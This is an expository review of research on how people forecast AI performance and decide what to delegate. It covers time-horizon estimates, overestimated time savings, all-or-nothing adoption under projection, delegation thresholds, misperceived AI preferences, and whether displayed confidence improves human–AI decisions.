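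The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. They found that human time predicted difficulty for AI well over the full range of tasks, but that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore rises much less between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks, although human time increases tenfold in both cases. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that AI success never rises with human time, so they could have missed a small rise between 2 and 30 minutes.

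Many of the jobs people give a chatbot would probably take them 2 to 30 minutes to do themselves. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern as software, knowing how long such a job takes a person barely helps predict whether the AI will succeed. It helps much more when deciding whether to hand over a whole day's work.

The human times are rough too. METR usually had about four engineers attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded, but for 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's estimate. Tasks also vary a good deal around the trend, so Nguyen and Fithian give each one its own difficulty. A forecast based on length can therefore be right on average but wrong about a particular task.

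METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. The models continued to improve rapidly at some tasks but were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR had them design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two jobs that take a person equally long can thus be very different for an AI, especially if a computer can check the result of only one.

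### How both patterns can hold

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported a mixture of these patterns in older models. The models generally did better on questions that people found easy, but the larger, more heavily trained ones made some mistakes at every level of difficulty. Earlier models had often avoided answering, while the newer ones were more likely to give a wrong answer that sounded sensible.

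This is compatible with METR's results and with the negative correlation in *Humanity's First Exam*, because the three studies compare different tasks. METR's tasks all involve software and range from a few seconds to many hours. An AI has far more chances to go wrong on a long project than on a short one, so success falls as tasks get longer. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* took people about a minute each and covered very different skills, and at least one model had already failed each of them. A strong overall trend can easily disappear among tasks of similar length, and selecting only questions that a model has failed can reverse what remains of it. Easy questions could pass that filter because, as Zhou and colleagues found, models never became fully reliable on them.

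How hard tasks are for people is therefore a reasonable guide to how well an AI will do them, if the tasks are the same kind of work and differ greatly in difficulty. For example, it is sensible to trust an AI to fix a bug but not to build a whole payment system. Human difficulty is a poor guide when tasks differ only slightly in difficulty or require very different skills, such as algebra and counting keys in a photograph.

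The August 2023 version of ChatGPT fits this account less well, because how hard people found the questions did not predict its success, even across a wide range of school maths. One possible reason is that Dreyfuss and Raux measured difficulty by the share of people who failed. This can differ from how long a task takes, since a short multiple-choice question can trick most people and a task made up of easy steps can take all day. If AI fails more often on tasks with more steps, time will predict its failures better than human error rates do. No study discussed here has compared the two measures on the same tasks.

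### Forecasts of the time saved

People deciding whether an AI is worth using also have to guess how much time and effort it will save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* tested these guesses across three studies with 2,691 American adults. The AI was GPT-4o, and the 24 tasks, such as adding two numbers, thanking a birthday guest or summarising a short text, each took less than five minutes.

A group of 600 people predicted how long tasks would take, and some of them compared working alone with using the AI. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, and the researchers randomly chose who would use the AI.

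| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated almost correctly how long they would take alone, but they expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. Using the AI saved them a little time overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the easier half of the tasks, using the AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

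Prompting was the main reason the task took longer than participants had predicted. They spent an average of 49 seconds on it, more than the 43 seconds they had predicted for the entire task, and then 38 seconds dealing with the reply. They might have overlooked the time spent prompting because writing a prompt doesn't feel like part of the job. They therefore underestimated the delegation rule's *k*, the time and effort needed for prompting and checking.

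AI's effect on completion time varied widely between tasks. It saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on rewriting a clumsy paragraph. It slowed people down by 35 seconds when they had to name the colour that black and white make, and by 31 seconds when they had to name an Olympic medallist. People seem to have had some sense of this, because they said they would use AI for 46% of the harder tasks and only 20% of the easier ones. But they overestimated how much time it would save on both kinds.

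The error seems to come from faith in AI specifically. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with help from another person, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent, and they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

Participants also overestimated how much effort the AI would save, but by less. They predicted that it would reduce effort by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and the actual reduction was 0.62. They were right about the effort of using AI but overestimated the effort of working alone. Since AI did reduce effort, someone who uses it to avoid thinking may be getting what they want even if it saves no time.

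Before comparing times, the researchers also discarded wrong and low-quality answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people using the AI. The time comparison therefore leaves out the AI users' small advantage in quality, although tasks this easy left little room for one.

### Forecasts of one's own use

People also underestimated how often they would use AI. Participants who made predictions said they would use it for 33% of the tasks. Another 498 people, who each did four tasks with a chatbot available on the same page, used it for 47%. The gap was largest on the easier tasks, where the predicted rate was 20% and the actual rate was 38%.

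This is weaker evidence than the results for time. People were asked how they would prefer to do a task, which isn't quite a prediction of what they would do. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, though some participants only wanted to check an answer or see what the chatbot would do. The chatbot was just below the answer box, which made it more tempting than one in another window. Since different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the results can't show that any individual was wrong about themselves.

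Using the AI didn't correct people's expectation that it would save them time. In the third study, 592 people were first required to do two tasks with the AI, two tasks without it, or a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks and chose whether to use the AI. Those who had just used it chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had just worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it generally was on tasks like these. Nobody showed them how long they had taken, so they had no clear evidence that they were wrong. Inertia may also explain part of the difference in use, since they made the choice straight after the first tasks.

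In the second study, participants who disliked thinking hard expected AI to save them more time than other participants expected. But in the first study, how much people enjoyed thinking did not predict how often they used AI, while their general optimism about AI did.

Some people hardly seemed to decide task by task. Of the 498 participants with a free choice, 17.5% used the AI for all four tasks and 20.7% never used it. If everyone's chance of using it had been 47% on each task, only about 5% would have used it for all four and 8% for none. The remaining participants still used AI more than the predictions implied, but the gap was no longer clearly larger on the easier tasks.

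## Why people hand over everything or nothing

Habit could explain much of why so many participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* used the chatbot for every task or for none. But in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, even people who learn from an AI's results end up giving it every type of task or none, when a split would do better. They call this all-or-nothing adoption. It can mean over-adoption (using AI for tasks people do better) or under-adoption (not using AI for tasks it does better).

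### Learning only from what the AI does

In the theory, a manager has two types of task, one easy for people and one hard. The manager can give each type to people or to an AI, so the AI gets none of the tasks, only the easy ones, only the hard ones or all of them. The manager knows how often people succeed at each type but not how often the AI does, and sees the AI's results only on the tasks it gets.

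This manager projects fully, judging how hard a task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for people. The manager also uses the ability model, attributing all of the AI's results to a single level of ability.

Dreyfuss and Raux use the Berk-Nash equilibrium to find out which choices can last. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed the concept for people whose assumptions about the world may be wrong. A choice is an equilibrium if it is the best one given what the person believes, and if no other belief they would consider fits the results of that choice better. The belief can still fit badly, since a manager who thinks only in terms of ability will settle on whichever level of ability is least wrong.

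Let $q_k$ be the AI's true success rate on tasks of type *k*, and $p_k(\theta)$ the rate the manager would expect from an AI with ability θ. The best-fitting ability is the one that minimises

$$\sum_k\left[q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k(\theta)}+(1-q_k)\ln\frac{1-q_k}{1-p_k(\theta)}\right],$$

where the sum covers only the types of task the AI does. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the expected rates match the true ones and grows as they move apart.

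If the AI does nothing, the sum is empty and every belief fits equally well, including the belief that the AI is worse than people at everything. So no adoption is always an equilibrium, however good the AI is. This part of the theorem doesn't depend on projection, because anyone with a low enough opinion of an AI will never try it, so they will never find out they are wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux contrast their manager with one who doesn't project and who makes the best choice in equilibrium, but the second manager is only guaranteed to choose best if they have tried the AI.

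Partial adoption, where the AI does only one type of task, is not an equilibrium unless the AI and people perform exactly equally well at that type. If the AI does better, the manager concludes that it has more ability than people. In the ability model, more ability never makes an agent worse at anything, so the manager expects the AI to be at least as good as people at the other type and hands that over too. If the AI does worse, the manager concludes that it has less ability and takes away the tasks it has.

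When the AI does everything, the manager looks for the one ability level that best explains its success rates on both easy and hard tasks. Full adoption lasts if that level is higher than people's. On Dreyfuss and Raux's graph of the two success rates, this is true of every AI above a downward-sloping line through the point for people.

### An example with 78%, 23% and 66%

In the experiment that Dreyfuss and Raux designed to test the theory, people succeed at 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI succeeds at 66% of both. The best choice is to give people the easy tasks and the AI the hard ones. As an illustration, suppose the manager's ability model follows the logistic curve. (The theorem doesn't require a particular curve, and another one would give somewhat different percentages.)

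People succeed on 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, or odds of about 3.5 to 1 and 0.3 to 1. Their odds are therefore about 12 times better on easy tasks. With a logistic curve, that ratio is the same at every level of ability, so a manager who projects fully expects the AI's odds to be about 12 times better on easy tasks too.

Suppose the manager starts with the best choice, giving the AI only the hard tasks, and sees it succeed at 66% of them, which is odds of about 1.9 to 1. The manager expects the odds on easy tasks to be twelve times as high, about 23 to 1, which is a 96% success rate. People succeed at only 78% of the easy tasks, so the manager abandons the best choice and gives the AI those tasks too.

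A manager who starts by giving the AI only easy tasks makes the opposite mistake. The AI succeeds at 66% of these tasks, compared with 78% for people. Dividing the AI's odds of success by 12 gives an expected success rate of 14% on hard tasks, below people's 23%. The manager therefore stops using the AI, although it succeeds almost three times as often as people on hard tasks.

If the AI does every task, no single level of ability can explain its 66% success rate on both easy and hard tasks. The level that fits best would give success rates of 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones. Both rates are higher than people's, so the manager keeps giving the AI every task.

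| Tasks the AI does | Expected AI success, easy | Expected AI success, hard | What the manager does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 96% | 66% | Gives the AI everything |
| Easy only | 66% | 14% | Gives the AI nothing |
| Both | 90% | 42% | Carries on |
| Neither | Any belief fits | Any belief fits | May never start |

Over ten tasks of each type, the split averages 14.4 successes, compared with 13.2 for full adoption and 10.1 for no adoption. Two managers with the same AI and the same way of thinking can end up about three successes apart, depending on which tasks they tried it on first.

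The manager with full adoption expects 9.0 successes on the easy tasks and 4.2 on the hard ones, a total of 13.2, which matches the AI's actual total. With a logistic curve and equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the best-fitting ability always predicts the total correctly. So a manager who watches only the total will not notice any error in the separate forecasts for easy and hard tasks.

A manager who kept separate tallies would expect 27 successes in 30 easy tasks but see about 20, a gap that is very hard to put down to bad luck. The equilibrium lasts only because the manager responds by revising their estimate of the AI's ability and never doubts that ability explains the results. This is the theory's most questionable assumption, since people often notice when something they were sure of keeps failing.

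The best fit predicts the total correctly, so in this example full adoption lasts exactly when the AI's success rates on the two types of task add up to more than people's, which add up to 101%. A manager who has tried the AI on everything therefore chooses correctly between using it for everything and using it for nothing, but projection makes them miss the option of using it for only one type. If the AI succeeds at 45% of each type, its rates add up to 90%, so the manager drops it and gets 10.1 successes. Using it for the hard tasks alone would give 12.3.

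Dreyfuss and Raux prove the theorem only for full projection, where λ, the weight on human difficulty, is 1. In the example, weaker projection usually has the same effect. Both types of task are equally difficult for the AI, so a manager who puts half the weight on human difficulty and half on the truth would expect 87% on the easy tasks after seeing its work on the hard ones, still well above 78%. The manager would split the tasks only if λ were below about 0.24.

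### Late adoption, then overuse

Dreyfuss and Raux also consider an AI that improves over time, from failing at everything to succeeding at everything. The best policy starts with no adoption, moves to partial adoption and ends with full adoption. A manager who projects skips the middle stage. They start using the AI later than they should, and then use it for too much.

If the AI in the same example is always equally good at hard and easy tasks, it becomes worth using on hard tasks when its success rate passes 23%, and on easy tasks when it passes 78%. The projecting manager switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything at 50.5%, where the AI's success rates on the two types of task add up to 101%.

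| AI's success rate | Best choice | Successes in 20 tasks | Projecting manager's choice | Successes in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nothing | 10.1 | Nothing | 10.1 |
| 40% | Hard tasks only | 11.8 | Nothing | 10.1 |
| 60% | Hard tasks only | 13.8 | Everything | 12.0 |
| 80% | Everything | 16.0 | Everything | 16.0 |

The manager gains nothing at the moment of the switch, because the AI's extra successes on hard tasks only offset its extra failures on easy ones. Using the AI only for hard tasks would have produced almost three more successes. The figures in the table are for a manager who keeps testing each new version. A manager who never tests them can stay at 10.1 successes even when the AI is nearly perfect.

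The prediction fits a familiar story about companies that ignore AI for years and then put it into everything, but a change of fashion or a fall in price would also explain it. The experiment didn't test this part of the theory because it kept the AI's accuracy fixed.

### The adoption experiment

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants on Prolific 60 practice problems from their collection of school maths questions. The 30 easy problems had a blue border and the 30 hard ones had a green border. For each problem, participants chose whether a random person or the AI would attempt it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. Each success earned them 3 cents. They then chose between people and the AI for ten more problems of each type, with a bonus of up to $2.

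One group met an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group met a "black box", with instructions that avoided comparing it to a human. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that people would project more onto Morgan, so they predicted that more people would give everything to Morgan than to the black box.

| Final choice | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
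|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for easy problems only, or for nothing | 11% | 12% |

The prediction held, and the best choice was also more common with the black box. The difference in full adoption is fairly clear (p = 0.016), but the difference in the best choice is only just significant (p = 0.046) and could have lost significance if one or two people had chosen differently.

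Most people did not choose an extreme. Even in the Morgan group, 55% chose the split that the theorem rules out for someone who projects fully. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for this by supposing that some people project fully and others don't. If so, full projectors are a minority, at least among people who have just seen 60 results with the type of each problem clearly marked.

Bad luck may also explain some of the full adoption. The AI was only 12 percentage points worse than people on the easy problems, and participants saw only one result for each problem, either a person's or the AI's. Someone who sent half the easy problems to a person and half to the AI would have had roughly a 15% chance of seeing the AI do better. About the same share of the black-box group gave the AI everything, so projection may be needed only to explain the extra full adoption in the Morgan group. Choosing the AI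 for everything also cost participants only about 12 cents on average, if the bonus rose evenly with each success.

The black-box description also lowered people's opinion of the AI in general. They expected less of it from the start and gave it fewer practice problems. When Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial forecasts, the gap in full adoption stayed at about 20 percentage points. But a lower opinion could still produce the whole pattern without any change in projection. The AI was far better than people on hard problems and slightly worse on easy ones, so a small loss of confidence would be enough to change people's decisions about the easy problems but not the hard ones. In both groups, nearly nine in ten people used the AI for the hard problems.

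Better evidence of projection is that people's forecasts for easy and hard problems were more strongly correlated for Morgan than for the black box. By the end of the practice problems, the black-box group's two forecasts were no longer correlated.

These results come from the second of two samples. The first was much larger, with 150 people in the Morgan group and 159 in the black-box group, which matches the 300 to 320 participants planned in the study's registration (Raux, 2024, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*). In that sample, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was not more common. The black-box description must therefore have led some people away from full adoption and into a different mistake, such as giving the AI nothing.

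Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation is that many participants in the first sample had misjudged how hard the two types of problem were for people, because they never had to solve them. When the researchers judged each choice by what the participant believed about the problems, the black box did lead to better choices. They then ran the smaller sample with one change, which was to describe the blue problems as grade school level and the green ones as high school level.

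The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the first results. Together, the two samples support the claim that a less human-like AI reduces full adoption, but they are weaker evidence that it improves decisions. Many real users will also be closer to the first sample, since they will have no label showing how hard a task is.

The registration also describes a possible experiment with easier problems, in which people should instead be more likely to give Morgan nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux report an experiment that tests only over-adoption, so the theorem is still the only support for under-adoption.

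The theorem should apply best within one subject, where it is reasonable to assume a single level of ability. Biswas and colleagues found that forecasts carried over only weakly between unrelated tasks, so getting a bad itinerary from an AI will probably not stop many people from using it to correct their spelling.

### Thresholds and the cost of checking

People with perfectly accurate beliefs can also end up delegating everything or nothing. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker nearly always does best at one of these extremes, and checking makes the switch between them more abrupt.

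In the illustration used earlier, a task done by hand is worth $4.5-C_w$, where $C_w$ is the effort it takes, and a task delegated without checking is worth 3.1. Checking with effort *s* adds

$$0.35\,(10.5-C_w)\,\phi(s)-s,$$

where φ(*s*) is the share of the AI's errors the worker catches. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and redoing a failed task is worth 10.5 before the effort of redoing it. Huang and colleagues set $\phi(s)=2\alpha s/(1+2\alpha s)$, so α measures how good the worker is at finding errors.

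For a worker who finds the task easy ($C_w$ = 1), doing it by hand is worth 3.5, so delegating is better only if checking adds more than 0.4, which happens when α is above about 0.35. Just below this value, the worker never uses the AI; just above it, they use it every time, do 0.75 units of checking and catch about 35% of its errors. Two colleagues with almost the same skills would therefore make opposite choices without either making a mistake.

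An employer may still have reason to worry about the enthusiast. Suppose instead that the task takes 2 units of effort by hand and the worker is poor at finding errors, with α below about 0.17. Checking is then not worth the effort, so the worker does best by delegating everything without checking, which raises their payoff from 2.5 to 3.1. The employer's payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9, because errors harm the employer more than the worker and the employer benefits less from the worker's saved effort. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the worker trusted the AI too much, even though the worker knew exactly how often it failed.

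This explains why someone would delegate all tasks of one type, but not why they would treat different types alike. A worker with easy and hard tasks would do the calculation separately for each type and could easily delegate one and keep the other. Huang and colleagues also find that a worker may delegate only some tasks of a single type if the cost of delegating isn't proportional to the amount delegated.

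A threshold produces all-or-nothing adoption across different types of task only if something forces a single decision about all of them. Gans has in mind subscriptions and workplace policies to use AI by default. With the success rates from the adoption experiment, a company that needed one policy for everything would be right to choose the AI, which yields 13.2 successes against 10.1. But a subscription fee alone wouldn't lead to overuse, because someone who has paid it still does best to use the AI only where it is better.

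Sorting tasks also takes time. In the example, the split earns 1.2 more successes than full adoption over 20 tasks, or 0.06 per task. If the time spent deciding who should do each task is worth more than 6% of a success, full adoption is the better choice. That could easily be true for a quick job like rewording a sentence.

### Cases that look the same

People may also be unable to sort the cases they should delegate from the ones they should keep. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies users who hand a decision to an AI without reviewing what it does. Each case has several yes-or-no features, and the user sees only some of them. Cases with the same visible features form a category. If four features matter and the user sees two, there are four categories, each containing four different cases that the user can't tell apart.

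Users compare the AI's average performance in a category with their own and make one decision for the whole category. If the AI is excellent at some cases and terrible at others, that decision will be wrong for some of them. The user who gave all 100 tasks an 80% chance of success treated them as a single category, and so delegated all of them or none.

Suppose a manager in the adoption example couldn't tell easy tasks from hard ones. They would see that the AI succeeds 66% of the time and people succeed 50.5% of the time, and would give the AI everything. The result is 13.2 successes, the same number the manager who projects gets, but it is the best anyone could do with that information. Labelling the tasks would let this manager split them correctly. It wouldn't help the manager who projects, who can already tell the tasks apart but draws the wrong conclusion from the difference.

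Categories can also make partial adoption last. Greenwood and colleagues describe a company that builds an AI agent for booking flights and finds that nobody uses it for business trips, because the right flight depends on the employer's rules and the traveller's schedule. The company does best to drop business trips from the training data and make the agent better at personal trips, even if it gets worse at business ones. Users then have even more reason to use it only for personal trips. Repeating this process leads to a design that further retraining doesn't improve, although a different design might be better.

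In the adoption experiment, coloured borders marked the two types of problem, participants saw each result without having to check it, and they could decide about each type separately. Both groups had the same problems and an equally accurate AI. The effort of checking and coarse categories therefore can't explain why more people gave everything to Morgan than to the black box. The remaining explanations are projection or a higher general opinion of Morgan. Outside the laboratory, all of these causes can operate at once, and a record of who uses AI for what would not be enough to tell them apart.

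### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Many decisions, such as how much to give to charity or how much risk to take with savings, have no right answer. An AI does these well only if it chooses what the user would have chosen. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, the economists Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine such choices, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Participants earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

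| Decision | People's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to bet on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many, out of 200 | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On the researchers' scale, where 0 means the prediction matches people's choices and 1 means it matches GPT-4o's, the predictions scored between 0.08 and 0.20. These scores slightly overstate how well people predicted GPT-4o's choices, because they ignore whether a prediction differed from people's own choices in the right direction. For the first bet, people expected GPT-4o to take more risk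 than they did. It took much less, but the prediction still scored 0.15.

People also expected GPT-4o to share their own tastes. Participants who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a version of the decision they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. GPT-4o's average choice didn't depend on who was predicting it, so participants' own tastes were no guide to it. More experience with AI made no clear difference to how strongly people expected GPT-4o to share their tastes or how accurately they predicted its choices.

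In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices. These participants relied on their own tastes slightly more than the first group had, but their average predictions were much more accurate. People therefore have a general habit of expecting others to be like themselves. The habit does less harm when they are predicting other people, because the average person's choice is close to what they expect.

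Participants never had to decide whether to delegate, so the consequences for delegation come from a mathematical model. In the model, the user has three options. They can choose without studying the details of the situation, for an average loss of 1. They can study the details first and then choose perfectly, for a loss of *c*. Or they can let the AI choose, for a loss of *b* squared, where *b* is the distance between the AI's choice and the ideal one. A user who expects the AI to choose as people do thinks this distance is only *rb*, where *r* is between 0 and 1.

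In this model, a better AI can leave the user worse off. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the effort of studying the details counts as a loss of 0.9. If the AI misses by 2.2, the user expects to lose $(0.5\times2.2)^2=1.21$ by delegating, so they study the details and lose 0.9. If the AI improves and misses by only 1.8, the user expects to lose 0.81, so they delegate and lose $1.8^2=3.24$. With accurate beliefs, they would have studied the details both times and lost 0.9 each time. Delegating remains worse for this user than studying the details until the AI misses by less than about 0.95.

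The harm is greater than in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory because this user never learns from the AI's choices. The manager in the maths example sees the AI's successes and failures, which keeps full adoption from being worse than no adoption. Decisions about taste give much less feedback. Someone whose AI gives too much to charity may never work out how much they would have given on their own.

Expecting an AI to share their tastes can lead some users to delegate and lose more than people with more unusual tastes, who don't delegate. Suppose the AI chooses perfectly for the average person, a user assumes it will go 40% of the way towards their own tastes, and the loss is the square of the miss. If the user's ideal choice is 1.6 away from the average, they expect a miss of 0.96 and a loss of about 0.92. They delegate whenever the effort of studying the details is greater than that, and lose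 2.56. A user whose ideal choice is 1.7 away expects a miss of 1.02 and a loss of about 1.04, so they don't delegate and never lose more than 1.

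## Whether showing the AI's confidence corrects the forecast

People can't see how likely an AI is to succeed at a particular task, so they guess from how hard the task would be for a human. They would have less need to guess if the AI displayed its chance of success. This confidence signal can be a percentage ("82% sure"), a label ("high confidence") or a phrase ("I'm not certain, but").

A confidence signal improves a decision only if four conditions hold. The model needs an internal estimate that tends to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. The number or phrase on the screen has to match that estimate, and the user has to give it about the weight it deserves. The user also needs a better option when the AI is unsure, such as working out the answer alone.

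### Where the number comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and treat the largest as its confidence. For other questions, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is true, and read the probability it gives to "true".

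Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. On exam questions, the confidence of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, had an AUC of 0.75, which means a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about three times in four. On trivia questions, the AUC for a small version of GPT-4o was 0.78.

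Confidence estimates taken from a model's probabilities can be far too high. In an image-based task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's raw probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but only 53% of its 554 placements were right. Rescaling the probabilities lowered the average confidence to 53%, but it added no information about which placements were wrong. The AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right placements from wrong ones, was 0.64 before rescaling and 0.62 after.

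The rescaled confidence had a Brier score of 0.27. Always guessing 53% would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Asking the model how confident it was, instead of reading its probabilities, gave almost the same score as the constant guess. Users shown either number would have learned how good GPT-4.1 was at the task overall, but little about which placements to check.

### What people infer from a fluent answer

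Most chatbots don't display these probabilities, so users judge confidence from the text. To test how well they do this, Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and its usual explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants were evaluating existing answers more than forecasting, but most knew too little about the exam subjects to check the answers directly.

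Participants' estimates had an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, only a little better than guessing. On the exam questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not participants considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

Some of this overestimation probably comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone with a fair impression of a chatbot from everyday use would have expected better. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own probabilities separated the same answers fairly well.

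In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words) and some gave only the answer and the phrase (9 words).

People gave the lowest estimates after "not sure" and the highest after "sure". They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the confidence phrase alone.

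Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has written an answer may also produce further text that fits it, much as people justify choices they have already made.

### Matching the words to the confidence

If people respond to phrases like "I am not sure", a developer could make the model use them when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with the data from the second experiment by keeping only the estimates from people who had seen the wording that matched the model's confidence in each answer. The matching wording was "not sure" below a lower cut-off, "sure" above a higher one, and "somewhat sure" in between.

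In the estimates that remained, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. The models' own probabilities were still generally better calibrated than people's estimates, but the gap was much smaller than with the usual explanations.

The improvement in discrimination follows almost automatically, because people lowered their estimates when they read "not sure" and the rule assigns that phrase to the answers most likely to be wrong. But no participant used a system that followed this rule, since the phrases in the experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence. People who used such a system might learn to trust its phrases more, or might stop noticing them after seeing them many times.

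Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much without a better one. After judging each exam answer, participants gave their own, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's would have been right 39% of the time.

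### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used a task to which people had a better chance of contributing. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle alone, participants saw an AI's answer, with a label saying the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. Instead of using a real AI, the researchers scripted its answers so that 10 of the 20 were right.

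On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label matched its performance: it was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. On seven, the label was misleading because the AI was either right but only slightly confident or wrong but highly confident. On the remaining five, the AI was moderately confident. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels.

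Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but these labels were never wrong, whereas a calibrated AI is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The 20-point and 2-point gains also come from the same people using the same system on different puzzles. The label was misleading on almost half of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label. The experiment is good evidence that people follow labels, but it can't show how much they would gain from a system with realistic ones.

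Misleading confidence labels did most of their harm when the AI was right. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index of how often people who had started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice, where a value above 1 means they rejected it more often than they accepted it. The index was 0.53 when the AI showed high confidence and 5.96 when it showed only slight confidence. People who had started with the right answer usually kept it even when the AI confidently disagreed. Showing too little confidence in correct answers can therefore make an AI much less useful.

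### Metacognitive sensitivity

Psychologists call how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. An AI can have it too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) worked out how much an AI's metacognitive sensitivity helps a person who can choose between their own answer and the AI's.

Let *h* be the person's chance of being right and *a* the AI's accuracy. If the AI's confidence separated its answers perfectly, the person would accept all the right ones and answer the rest alone, for a total accuracy of $a+(1-a)h$. With imperfect confidence, the person should accept the AI's answer only when its confidence is above a certain switch point. Their accuracy is then

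$$h\,[\,a\,\Phi(r)+(1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\,]+a\,[\,1-\Phi(r)\,],\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}h-\operatorname{logit}a}{d}-\frac d2 .$$

Here *d* is the gap, in standard deviations, between the AI's typical confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. Logit is the log of the odds. Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first part of the formula covers the questions the person answers alone, and the second covers the right answers they accept from the AI.

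Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer, with its confidence from 0 to 100, and could change their own answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, so the "ideal user" column applies the formula to someone with a 55% chance of being right on every question.

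| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Ideal user's accuracy | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Better confidence raised participants' accuracy from 67% to 78% although the AI didn't get a single extra question right. An AI that was 11 percentage points less accurate was just as useful, provided its confidence was nearly perfect. (Participants could slightly beat the "ideal" figure because they had some idea which of their own answers were shaky.)

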